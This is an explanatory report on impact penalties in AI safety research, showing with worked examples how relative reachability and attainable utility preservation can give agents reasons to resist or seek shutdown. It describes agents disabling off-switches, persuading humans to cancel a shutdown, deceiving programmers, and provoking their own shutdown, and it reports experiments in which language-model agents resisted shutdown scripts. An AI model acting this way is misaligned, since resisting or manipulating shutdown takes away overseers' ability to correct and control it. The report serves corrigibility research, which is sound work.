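# Survival incentives from penalties on changes in attainable utility and reachability

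## Impact penalties, off-switches and survival incentives

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers its reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task requires. Researchers proposed such penalties because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path, and a designer who remembers the vase will forget something else. A general penalty for disruption would discourage the robot from breaking the vase and from damaging whatever the designer forgot.

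Two well-known proposals measure disruption by what the agent is still able to do. Relative reachability measures which situations the agent could still reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well it could still do at a range of goals. An agent that has been shut down can't reach other situations or achieve any goals, so either penalty can count shutdown as the largest possible disruption, in which case the agent scores better by disabling its off-switch. Whether this happens depends on details of the formula, mainly which situation the penalty compares with the agent's actual one.

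### An agent and what it could do

Both proposals place the agent in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states (full descriptions of a situation, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is intact), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function that gives points for taking an action in a state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a point earned two steps from now is worth γ² points today. One of the actions is the no-op, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a no-op has the same effect as the agent being off for that step.

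Two functions measure how good a situation is for a given goal. V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts optimally. Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent must take action a first and then acts optimally. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it spends painting, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Painting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V(s) is 10. If the robot starts with a no-op (∅) and then paints forever, it gets 0.9 × 10, so Q(s,∅) is 9.

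Attainable utility is a number of this kind, usually for a goal the agent isn't pursuing. The painting robot could also stack pallets, and its attainable utility for stacking is the reward it would collect if it stopped painting and stacked as well as it could. Alexander Turner, who introduced the idea in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, compared it to the additional dollars a person could get within, say, a year by acting optimally, as opposed to the dollars they already have. Goals used only to measure the agent's abilities in this way are called auxiliary reward functions.

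Reachability, written R(x;y), measures how reliably and quickly the agent can get from state x to state y. It is the expected value of a discount factor raised to the number of steps the trip takes, assuming the agent takes the best route. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent's current state has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0.

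All these quantities measure what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. A robot that has stood idle for an hour in a quiet room can still reach every state it could reach before, and its attainable utilities are intact. If a human switches it off permanently, its attainable utilities collapse. In Turner's formulation they fall to 0, because the agent receives no further observations that could count toward any goal. A single no-op may resemble one step of being off, but only shutdown removes the agent's options.

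### From ability to penalty

To turn abilities into a charge, a designer compares the agent's actual situation with a reference situation, the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s,a) − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the deviation. The weight is there to let intended effects through. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the charge. The few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not. This way of setting up the problem has lasted: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature in the same terms, as a baseline plus a penalty on deviations from it.

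Relative reachability came first, in June 2018, from Victoria Krakovna's group at DeepMind. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, presented it as a repair of two older ideas. If a penalty charges the agent for making the starting state unreachable, the agent has a reason to stop every irreversible event around it, including a human eating food. If a penalty charges for any distance from the default outcome, saving a vase costs as much as breaking one. Combining the ideas, and asking only whether the default outcome is still reachable, leaves a hole too. After one unavoidable irreversible act, such as cracking the eggs, the charge is already at its maximum and further damage is free. Relative reachability closes the hole by averaging the losses over all states:

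d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states. Suppose a toy world has four states, and breaking a vase makes two of them unreachable. One is the baseline state, which has reachability 1 from the baseline, and the other is a state one step away, which has reachability 0.9. The remaining two states are no harder to reach than they are from the baseline. The deviation is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, and the agent's penalty is β times that. Breaking a second vase would make more states unreachable and increase the penalty.

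Turner's AUP followed later the same year. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave it the compact form that most later work uses:

Penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

AUP reward = r(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

Each i is one auxiliary reward function. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ has the same role as β. Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 after a no-op, and an action would change them to 4 and 8. The changes are 6 and 2, the scale is 16, and the ratio is 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the agent loses about a third of a point.

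AUP was meant to let designers correct an agent's reward function after seeing it go wrong. Rewriting the function is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal required. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals has probably kept its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not among the auxiliary goals, which can be random. This works only if abilities rise and fall together. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the intuition that being able to do one thing often goes with being able to do another, and someone who dies can do neither. Shutdown therefore counts as a large change in these formulas, because it reduces the agent's ability to achieve nearly all the goals at once, while breaking a vase affects only the goals that involve vases.

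*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot observe the full state. It makes AUP one of five separate parts of an agent's objective, ranked below deference to humans and below keeping the off-switch working.

### Summary functions and baselines

Krakovna and colleagues treat both penalties as value-difference measures, and so does *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023). Such a measure subtracts the current value of each state or auxiliary goal from its value at the baseline, applies a summary function to each difference, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Relative reachability sums over states, and AUP sums over auxiliary goals. The summary function is a separate choice, and a designer can combine any of the ones below with either measure.

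| Summary function | Charge for a difference d (baseline minus current) | Value falls from 10 to 4 | Value rises from 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only | d if positive, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Symmetric | absolute value of d | 6 | 3 |
| Increase-only | −d if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3 |

Relative reachability in its original form is decrease-only, while AUP is symmetric, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner argued for penalizing gains in *Towards a New Impact Measure* because an agent that becomes better able to achieve a wide range of goals gains power, and an agent that gathers power has a large impact even if it has broken nothing yet. An increase-only penalty still penalizes these gains but not losses.

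The remaining choice is the baseline, the situation with which the agent's current situation is compared. The starting-state baseline is the situation at the start of the episode. The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would result if the agent did nothing instead of its present action, given everything it did earlier. Naiff and Goel call roughly the same choices initial state, initial inaction and future inaction.

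Suppose a robot has moved a vase from the floor to a shelf while people nearby ate lunch, and it is now about to paint a wall. In the starting-state baseline, the vase is on the floor and the lunch is uneaten. In the inaction baseline, the vase is still on the floor but the lunch is gone, since people would have eaten it anyway. In the stepwise baseline, the vase is on the shelf, the lunch is gone and the wall is unpainted. The AUP formula above uses the stepwise baseline, because Q(s,∅) starts from the present state s. For effects that take several steps to appear, both research groups extend the comparison with an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing for several steps after the action.

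A shutdown can sit on either side of such a comparison: in the agent's actual future, in the reference, or in both.

### Requirements for an agent with an off-switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what designers should want from an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent someone from pressing it, to press it itself, or to get someone else to press it. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

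Soares and colleagues used a small model to explain why an agent should not bring about its own shutdown. The agent receives one payoff for shutting down after its button is pressed and its ordinary payoff if nobody presses it. If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent will give up some payoff to keep the button unpressed, for instance by deceiving its programmers. If the shutdown payoff is too high, the agent will give up some payoff to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it might do harm on purpose so that alarmed programmers press it. Turner and colleagues likewise intend AUP to produce an agent that accepts shutdown and has no incentive to shut itself down.

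*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops the 2015 ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to switch it off. It still requires the agent not to try to prevent shutdown requests, but only in specified circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. This disagreement has a limited effect on how to judge an impact penalty. Where shutdown is desirable, a penalty that gives the agent an incentive to disable its off-switch fails under both versions. One that encourages it to provoke a shutdown clearly violates only the 2015 version.

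### The task and the penalty as sources of a survival incentive

A survival incentive is any feature of an agent's objective that makes preventing its own shutdown score higher than allowing it. The familiar source is the task, because an agent that maximises expected reward cannot earn the reward when it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stress in *The Off-Switch Game* that this requires no built-in instinct for self-preservation, and they quote Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." So for almost any goal, an agent capable enough to consider its off-switch has some reason to keep people away from it.

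Language models that act as agents show behaviour that fits this account, and neither of the two results described here needs an impact penalty to explain it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs, also reports that agents' stated reasons for not complying included prioritising the task, as well as doubts about whether the request had authority.

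The penalty itself can also create a survival incentive, even when there is no task left to do. Suppose a robot has finished its work and will earn the same task reward whether it is on or off. Suppose also that its objective includes a relative reachability penalty with a starting-state baseline, and that at the start the robot was on and could reach nearly every state. After shutdown it can reach almost none, so the penalty is close to its maximum, provided the objective still counts penalties once the robot is off, which is a separate design decision. Disabling the switch also incurs a penalty, because it makes every state with a working switch unreachable. But that might be half of all states, while shutdown removes nearly all of them. The robot therefore gets a smaller penalty if it disables the switch than if it is shut down, which gives it a reason to stay on even though its task doesn't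 require it.

Turner raised this worry in the post that introduced AUP. He wrote that relative reachability agents "might have increased survival incentives" because, once switched off, they can't reach any of the states they could reach at the start. In theory, a designer can isolate the effect by making the task reward constant, so that any remaining advantage of staying on must come from the penalty.

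An impact penalty can also discourage survival. Suppose a robot predicts that if it does nothing, a human will switch it off within two steps. If the inaction rollout is long enough to include the shutdown, the reference is a robot that is off, so escaping shutdown counts as a gain in ability. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot hiding in the factory. A symmetric penalty penalizes that gain and so works against survival, while a decrease-only penalty doesn't apply to it. Under a decrease-only penalty, the robot may well hide, but it would do so to finish its task, an incentive the penalty does nothing to offset.

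## Calculating what the penalty charges for being switched off

The penalty for shutdown depends on the reference. Here the reference is an agent that is on and stays on, which is what the starting-state baseline supplies for any agent that was on when the episode began. A reference agent that is itself about to be off gives different answers and needs separate treatment. The toy cases below apply the published formulas to numbers invented for this report.

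### The charge under AUP

Consider a single auxiliary goal that pays 1 point for every step the agent is on and nothing when it is off. Turner and colleagues use this goal as an illustration. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 10 points to an agent that stays on and 0 to an agent that is off, so shutdown loses 10. The scale is also 10, since a no-op leaves the agent on. That gives

charge for shutdown = λ × 10/10 = λ

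At the default λ of 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 points for being switched off. Completing the task in the paper's test environments earns 1 point, so the penalty is large but not prohibitive.

If the agent has three auxiliary goals worth 10 each, and one of them needs an intact vase, breaking the vase reduces that goal's value to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The agent loses 10 out of 30, so the penalty is a third of λ, or about 0.22 points. Shutdown reduces all three values to 0, so the penalty is the full λ.

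These figures compare the situations after the switch-off. The learning rule in *Conservative Agency* also counts the auxiliary reward for the step in which the agent acts, so an action that immediately turns the agent off still earns 1 point on the "stay on" goal. The loss is therefore 9 out of 10, and in general the penalty is γλ. With the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, the difference is very small.

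Results from Turner and colleagues confirm the arithmetic. In most of their environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal square, and every auxiliary goal is then worth 0. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing its job. When they set λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps both the formula and this result. If completing a task and being switched off both end the episode, AUP penalizes them equally.

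### Why no loss can be larger

Suppose that auxiliary rewards are never negative and that being off has value 0. No attainable utility can then fall below 0, so the one for goal i can fall by at most Qᵢ(s,∅), its full value. Total losses across the goals therefore can't exceed Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅). This sum is the scale, which divides the losses before they are multiplied by λ, so the penalty for losses can't exceed λ. Shutdown reaches this limit because it reduces every attainable utility to 0.

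The limit doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. If its three goals are worth only 0.1 each, shutdown removes the full 0.3 and the penalty is still λ. Other disasters can incur the same penalty, such as a robot falling down a shaft with its power on, if none of its auxiliary goals yields any reward at the bottom.

The penalty for gains has no such ceiling. Suppose a no-op leaves three goals worth 0.1 each, and another action would raise each to 10. The total change is 29.7 and the scale is 0.3, so a symmetric penalty is 99λ. An action that produces gains can therefore have a larger impact than shutdown, even though shutdown is the largest possible loss under AUP.

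The 2018 version of AUP, which Turner posted under the name TurnTrout, has a different divisor and therefore a different limit. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the raw penalty for one action can't exceed 1. The agent divides this raw penalty by the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, multiplied by an impact budget. In one of the post's examples, three goals each have a value of 1 while the agent is on, the reference action has a penalty of 0.5, the budget is 1, and the agent expects with 95% probability that a human will switch it off. Shutting itself down changes something only in the other 5% of cases, so the scaled penalty is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If the agent were certain to stay on unless it shut itself down, the scaled penalty would be 1/0.5 = 2, which no plan could offset because task utility in that version never exceeds 1.

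The penalty for shutdown matters only in comparison with the penalty for preventing it. If "stay on" is the only auxiliary goal, disabling the off-switch incurs no penalty, because the goal is worth 10 whether or not the switch works. The penalty for shutdown is therefore higher by the full λ. Nayebi suggests including an auxiliary goal that scores 1 while the switch works. If the AUP formula includes such a goal, also worth 10, disabling the switch loses 10 out of 20. Shutdown loses all 20 if the designer decides that the switch no longer counts as working once the agent is off. If the designer decides that it still counts, the second goal keeps its value after shutdown, so shutdown also loses 10 and the two penalties are equal.

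### The charge under relative reachability

Relative reachability counts states, so calculating it requires a complete list of them. In this example, a robot can move freely among nine squares, and its off-switch either works or doesn't. That makes 18 states, plus one for being off, for a total of 19. The robot can disable the switch but can't repair it, and nobody can turn the robot off without a working switch. For simplicity, we ignore travel time, so a state has reachability 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't.

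At the start the robot is on and its switch works, so it can reach all 19 states. After shutdown it can reach only the state it is in:

shutdown: 18/19 ≈ 0.95

After disabling the switch it can still move among the nine squares. It has lost the nine states with a working switch and also the off state:

disabling: 10/19 ≈ 0.53

Shutdown again produces the largest possible loss, which is 18 in this world. An agent's current state always has reachability 1, so one of the 19 terms in the sum is always 0. A sealed closet with room for one robot would produce the same loss, as would any other state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls such states 1-cycles and notes that many decision problems represent shutdown as one. Agents with ordinary goals tend to avoid them because they cut off options. Relative reachability adds an explicit penalty for losing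 those options.

The gap widens as the world gets bigger. With n squares, the fraction lost is 2n/(2n+1) for shutdown and (n+1)/(2n+1) for disabling. With 100 squares, these are 0.995 and 0.502, and as n grows they approach 1 and 1/2. The weight β multiplies both penalties, so it can't change which is larger.

The order of the two charges depends on how the designer describes being off. Suppose the list of states also records which square the robot is on when it shuts down, giving nine off states and 27 states in all. Shutdown now loses 26/27, or 0.96, and disabling loses 18/27, or 0.67, because it rules out nine off states instead of one. If people are also sure to carry the inert robot through every square eventually, each off state leads to the other eight, so shutdown also loses only 18/27 and the two charges are equal.

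The penalty for shutdown also depends on whether it is permanent. In the 19-state example, let p be the probability that people will restart the robot with its switch working. Each of the other 18 states then has reachability p from the off state, so the penalty for shutdown is 18(1 − p)/19. This is less than the 10/19 for disabling the switch whenever p is above 4/9. A robot that puts the chance of a restart at one half therefore gets a smaller penalty for complying than for disabling the switch, under the same formula.

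### The value assigned to being off

The AUP calculation assumed that being off is worth 0. In Turner's 2018 version this is true by definition, since every utility function must assign 0 to an empty record of observations. In *Conservative Agency* it follows because shutdown ends the episode. Nayebi's impossibility proof uses a null state, where the agent gets a reward of 0 forever.

Reinforcement learning code also usually sets the value of terminal states to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) attributes this convention to the view that nothing is known about what comes after the end, and argues that zero isn't neutral. Zero is lower than anything the agent could get by carrying on if all the rewards in a task are positive, and higher if they are all negative.

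*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out what this means for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. It proves that receiving no more observations has the same value as entering a permanent state with reward 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that state is the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids certain death. Shifting the range to between −1 and 0 makes it the best possible outcome, and the agent seeks death. The shift would make no difference to an agent that lived forever, because it would lower the value of every option by the same amount.

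The same effect occurs in practical systems. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) studies agents that learn a task by earning reward for resembling an expert. One common reward formula is never negative, while the state after the episode ends has an implicit reward of 0, so the agent gets a bonus for every step it survives. In the paper's three-state example, the expert goes straight to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent earns more by stepping back and forth first unless the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last. Under this formula, the first reward is more than 60% of the last, so the agent gains by delaying. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, turns the example into two tasks, one with a reward of +1 per step and the other with −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well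 on one and badly on the other.

These results all concern the reward the agent maximises. They also apply to AUP because an attainable utility is what the agent would get if it maximised the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random between 0 and 1, so no state could give less auxiliary reward than being off.

The table adds a constant to every auxiliary reward in the earlier example of three goals worth 10 each. It compares an off state that ends the episode, and so never receives the constant, with a lasting off state that does.

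| Constant added per step | Value of each goal while on | Charge for breaking the vase | Charge for shutdown, episode ends | Charge for shutdown, lasting off state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 | 0.17λ | λ | 0.5λ |
| 0 | 10 | 0.33λ | λ | λ |
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.67λ | λ | 2λ |
| −0.75 | 2.5 | 1.33λ | λ | 4λ |

With a lasting off state, the penalty for shutdown is always three times the penalty for the vase. When shutdown ends the episode, the ratio depends on the constant, going from six in the top row to less than one in the bottom row. The proof that no loss can be larger than the loss from shutdown doesn't apply to the bottom row, because some of the auxiliary rewards there are negative.

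If the designer subtracts a full point per step, each goal is worth 0 both while the agent is on and after the episode ends, so shutdown loses nothing. The scale is also 0, so the designer has to divide instead by the penalty for some mild action, an alternative that Turner and colleagues offer. With that divisor, the charge for shutdown is 0. Subtracting more than a point makes shutdown a gain, which a symmetric penalty charges for but a decrease-only penalty doesn't.

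This seems to conflict with a result in *Conservative Agency* that adding a constant b to an auxiliary reward leaves the penalty unchanged. The proof adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, and the addition cancels when the formula subtracts one value from another. But b/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving b at every step forever. The result therefore holds if shutdown puts the agent in a lasting off state, but fails if shutdown ends the episode, because then only one of the two values includes this term.

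A designer can also set the value of being off directly. If an auxiliary goal gives c points per step in a lasting off state and 1 point per step while the agent is on, the loss in the first example is 10(1 − c) and the penalty is λ(1 − c). The penalty at c = 0.5 is half what it is at c = 0, and at c = 1 there is none. Kostrikov and colleagues did something similar for the task reward, letting the agent learn a reward for the state after the end instead of fixing it at 0. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes much further and discusses making shutdown the AI's primary goal. He also warns that the system might create other powerful systems before shutting down, to make sure that it stays off.

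### A lasting off state or the end of the episode

The penalties for shutdown and for disabling also depend on how long they continue to apply. *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) describes two common ways to represent the end of an episode. The process can enter a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever, or it can stop with a probability that depends on the current state. The two give the same total for an ordinary task reward but not for an impact penalty, because the penalty in a lasting off state is not 0 unless the designer sets it to 0.

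A planning agent chooses before it acts, by adding up the rewards it predicts for each course of action. Penalties for the steps after shutdown can therefore affect its choice, even though the machine will be off by then, but only if the predicted total includes those steps.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty at every time step. Suppose the 19-state robot has a starting-state baseline, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 1 and no task reward left to earn. A human is about to press its off switch, and the robot can either comply or disable the switch. With this discount factor, a constant penalty that continues forever adds up to ten times its size per step.

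| | Charge per step | Total if being off lasts | Total if shutdown ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch | 0.53 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

If being off is a lasting state, disabling the switch lowers the robot's total penalty by more than 4 points, which creates a survival incentive. If shutdown ends the episode, the robot receives a single penalty of 0.95 when it goes off, while a robot that has disabled its switch continues to be penalized for the lost states. Complying then gives the lower total by more than 4 points. Complying has the lower penalty even in a short episode, since two steps with a disabled switch add up to 0.53 + 0.9 × 0.53, or about 1.0. The same penalty with the same baseline can therefore give the robot a reason to resist shutdown or to accept it, depending on whether shutdown ends the episode, which a designer may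 never have chosen deliberately.

Ending the episode at shutdown can also give the agent a reason to bring about its own shutdown, which the 2015 requirements for an agent with an off-switch rule out. An impact penalty can only lower the agent's reward, so the agent does better when the episode ends sooner, as in the *DERAIL* task that gives a reward of −1 per step. Suppose a robot has caused some lasting damage and is penalized 0.3 points per step for it. Staying on will lower its reward by 3 points in total, while shutting down will lower it by a little under 1 point and prevent further penalties.

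Krakovna and colleagues observed this difference in their experiments. In their off-switch environment, where interruption ends the episode, agents with decrease-only penalties and an inaction baseline disabled the switch, while agents with symmetric penalties did not. The researchers note that this pattern does not hold in an older test environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

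AUP in its usual stepwise form is less sensitive to this choice. It penalizes an action once, when the agent takes it. In a lasting off state, every action has the same value as a no-op, so there is no further difference to penalize. The scale is also 0 there, so the designer has to define 0 divided by 0. With a starting-state baseline, AUP keeps penalizing the agent for every step it is off. If AUP divides by the scale at the start, the penalty is λ per step, or a discounted total of 10λ at a discount factor of 0.9. Disabling the switch still incurs no penalty if "stay on" is the only auxiliary goal.

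## Choosing the comparison: what would have happened otherwise, and how far ahead to look

The reference can be an agent that gets switched off. Suppose a human is already crossing the room to switch the robot off, and the penalty compares the robot's behavior with what happens when it does nothing. The reference is then an inert robot, so complying incurs no penalty, while escaping does if the penalty counts gains.

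### Reference and outcome

The agent can be on or off in the reference, and on or off in the outcome, which gives four cases. The table uses the "stay on" goal, which at γ = 0.9 has a value of 10 if the agent stays on and 0 if it is off. The penalties are raw differences, before any scaling or weighting.

| Reference | Outcome | Decrease-only | Symmetric | Increase-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0 | 0 |
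| On | Off | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decrease-only penalty applies when the agent shuts down but the reference has it on, and an increase-only penalty applies when the agent stays on but the reference has it off. The symmetric penalty applies in both cases, so it can push an agent towards survival in one situation and away from it in another. The claims that AUP makes agents resist shutdown and that it makes them accept shutdown may therefore both be correct readings of the formula.

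The problem with the bottom row is easy to miss. If the penalty compares only situations after the shutdown, a robot that will be off whatever it does can break every vase in the building without penalty, because once off, it can do nothing with a vase, broken or not. *Towards a New Impact Measure* has a rule for this case. A small reference action sets the unit of impact, and that action also makes no difference to an agent that is certain to be off, so the unit is 0. The agent then applies a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the no-op. This is more than any plan can earn, so the agent does nothing until it goes off.

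The same four cases appear in the 19-state world, where a robot moves among nine squares and can disable its off-switch but not repair it. The table also includes another response, in which the robot talks the human out of the shutdown without disabling the switch.

| Reference | What the robot does | Decrease-only | Symmetric | Increase-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, switch working | Complies | 18/19 | 18/19 | 0 |
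| On, switch working | Disables the switch | 10/19 | 10/19 | 0 |
| On, switch working | Talks the human out of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Disables the switch | 1/19 | 10/19 | 9/19 |
| Off | Talks the human out of it | 0 | 18/19 | 18/19 |

When the reference is the off state, a robot that disables its switch gains nine reachable states, those in which it moves around with a disabled switch. It loses one, the off state, which it can no longer enter. The penalty is therefore 9/19 for gains alone, 1/19 for losses alone and 10/19 for both.

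The symmetric charge for disabling the switch is 10/19 under either reference, but the charge for complying falls from 18/19 to 0, which is enough to reverse the incentive.

The effect of raising the weight β therefore depends on the reference. Suppose staying on would earn the robot 1 more point of task reward and the penalty applies once. With an on reference, disabling the switch beats complying by 1 + 8β/19 under a symmetric penalty, so a designer who raises β to make the robot more careful gives it a stronger reason to resist. With an off reference, disabling the switch earns 1 − 10β/19 and complying earns 0, so the robot complies once β exceeds 1.9. A decrease-only penalty with an off reference also favours complying, but so weakly that β would have to exceed 19 for the robot to comply.

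Under an on reference, persuading the human not to shut the robot down gets the smallest penalty of any response, since it leaves the robot with everything it had at the start. Under an off reference, the symmetric penalty for persuasion is 18/19, which is higher than the penalty for disabling the switch, because a robot with a working switch can reach more states than a robot without one. A designer might well prefer disabling the switch to have the higher penalty, since a robot that has persuaded the human to cancel one shutdown can still be made to accept the next.

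In AUP, dividing by the scale makes the penalty for escaping shutdown much larger than any penalty for being switched off, because the penalty for a loss of attainable utility is at most λ. Suppose the next no-op ends in shutdown. The agent earns 1 point on the "stay on" goal during that step and nothing afterwards, so the scale is 1. Disabling the switch is worth 10 points on that goal, a difference of 9, so the penalty is 9λ. At a discount factor of 0.996, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty is 249λ, or about 167 points at the default λ, while finishing the task earns 1 point.

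### Which baseline supplies which reference

The starting-state baseline supplies an on reference whenever the agent was on at the start. Nothing that people decide later can change that.

The inaction baseline compares the robot with an idle one, so the penalty depends on what people would have done with an idle robot. Suppose they switch the robot off at six every evening, whatever it has done that day. An idle robot would be on until six, so a robot that switches itself off at noon is penalized for the loss. After six an idle robot would be off, so a robot that is still running is penalized for the gain, if the penalty covers gains. If people shut the robot down because of something it did, the shutdown counts as a loss, since an idle robot would have stayed on.

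The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment on. In this reference outcome, the robot is off if doing nothing would lead to shutdown within the period that the penalty covers. Doing nothing is never penalized, because it is compared with itself, so a robot that stands still while someone presses the shutdown button incurs no penalty. If nobody is about to press the button, the robot stays on in the reference outcome, and pressing the button itself would incur a penalty for the loss. With a symmetric penalty, the agent therefore accepts shutdown and has no reason to bring it about, which is the combination that Turner and colleagues want.

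That reasoning assumes that the robot will be shut down even if it does nothing. Some shutdowns need the agent's cooperation, for instance when people send a request and the agent has to run the shutdown procedure itself. If the agent ignores the request and nobody follows up, it stays on. The agent is then on in all three baselines, so both decrease-only and symmetric penalties fully penalize it for complying. A baseline has the agent off only if someone would cut the power after it ignored the request, and a stepwise penalty would also have to look far enough ahead to include that. So a designer who relies on an inaction baseline should check that the off-switch works on an agent that does nothing.

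The baselines also differ in how long the penalty lasts. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised for an escape when it happens. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty continues for as long as the robot is on, because the robot is off in the reference. Suppose the robot persuades the humans not to switch it off at six o'clock, and leaves its switch working. A symmetric penalty is then 18/19 at every step until the robot goes off, so it has a reason to finish its work quickly and switch itself off. This is an example of offsetting, where an agent collects its reward and then undoes the result to return to the baseline. In the standard example, a robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to be destroyed. Switching itself off late is less perverse, but the robot still shuts down on its own schedule instead of the humans'.

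One proposed fix for offsetting creates a survival incentive. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a proposal to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where its task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. They object that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a new reason to prevent shutdown. This incentive comes from the task reward, but the designer would have structured the reward this way to correct a problem with the baseline.

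### When shutdown is only likely

An agent usually doesn't know whether someone will switch it off, so the reference is a mixture of staying on and being switched off. In TurnTrout's 2018 example, the agent expects to be shut down with 95% probability. If it does nothing, each of its three auxiliary goals has an expected value of 0.05, and disabling the switch raises that to 1. With the unit of impact at 0.5, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which exceeds the budget of 1, while the penalty for switching itself off is only 0.1.

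If p is the probability of shutdown, the penalty is 2p for disabling the switch and 2(1 − p) for self-shutdown. Self-shutdown has the larger penalty when p is below 0.5, the two are equal at 0.5, and disabling the switch has the larger penalty above that.

Task utility in this version never exceeds 1, so disabling the switch can raise the agent's expected task utility by at most p, which is half the penalty of 2p. The agent complies at any probability of shutdown, but only because the designer set the unit and the budget so that their product is below 1. With a budget of 3, the penalty falls to 2p/3. An agent that can earn 1 by staying on and nothing otherwise would then disable its switch, even though the reference has not changed.

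In another of TurnTrout's examples, the reference changes partway through. The human must now spend a turn bringing out the off-switch before pressing it, and the agent initially believes there is a 0.1% chance that the human will do so. Disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Once the agent sees the human bring out the switch, it becomes nearly certain of being shut down, and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 1.9, so it does nothing and is shut down.

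The penalty for disabling the switch has risen about a thousandfold in one turn, but the benefit has risen by the same factor, so the agent isn't rewarded for acting early. This depends on the agent counting every shutdown it might face. In the 2018 version, the comparison runs to the end of a long planning period, for which the post suggests a hundred years. Penalties calculated over only a short period lose this protection.

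### Two arguments about the same formula

In 2018 a reader of Turner's post described an agent that was almost certain it could seize control from humans. The humans would soon put it in a box, where it could achieve much less. The reader asked whether AUP would penalise seizing control or being boxed more, and guessed being boxed, since seizing control preserves the agent's abilities. Turner answered that seizing control would be penalised more. AUP measures impact against what happens if the agent does nothing, which here is being boxed.

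The reader compared the agent's abilities before and after the boxing, which is an on reference, and the guess is correct under that reference. Turner was using an off reference, or close to one. Part of the confusion came from the slogan that impact is change in the ability to achieve goals, which omits what the change is relative to. Another reader in the discussion noticed that the slogan, taken literally, implies a high penalty for shutdown as well as for seizing control. That reader wrote that adding "relative to doing nothing" would remove this implication but make the slogan clumsier and harder to understand.

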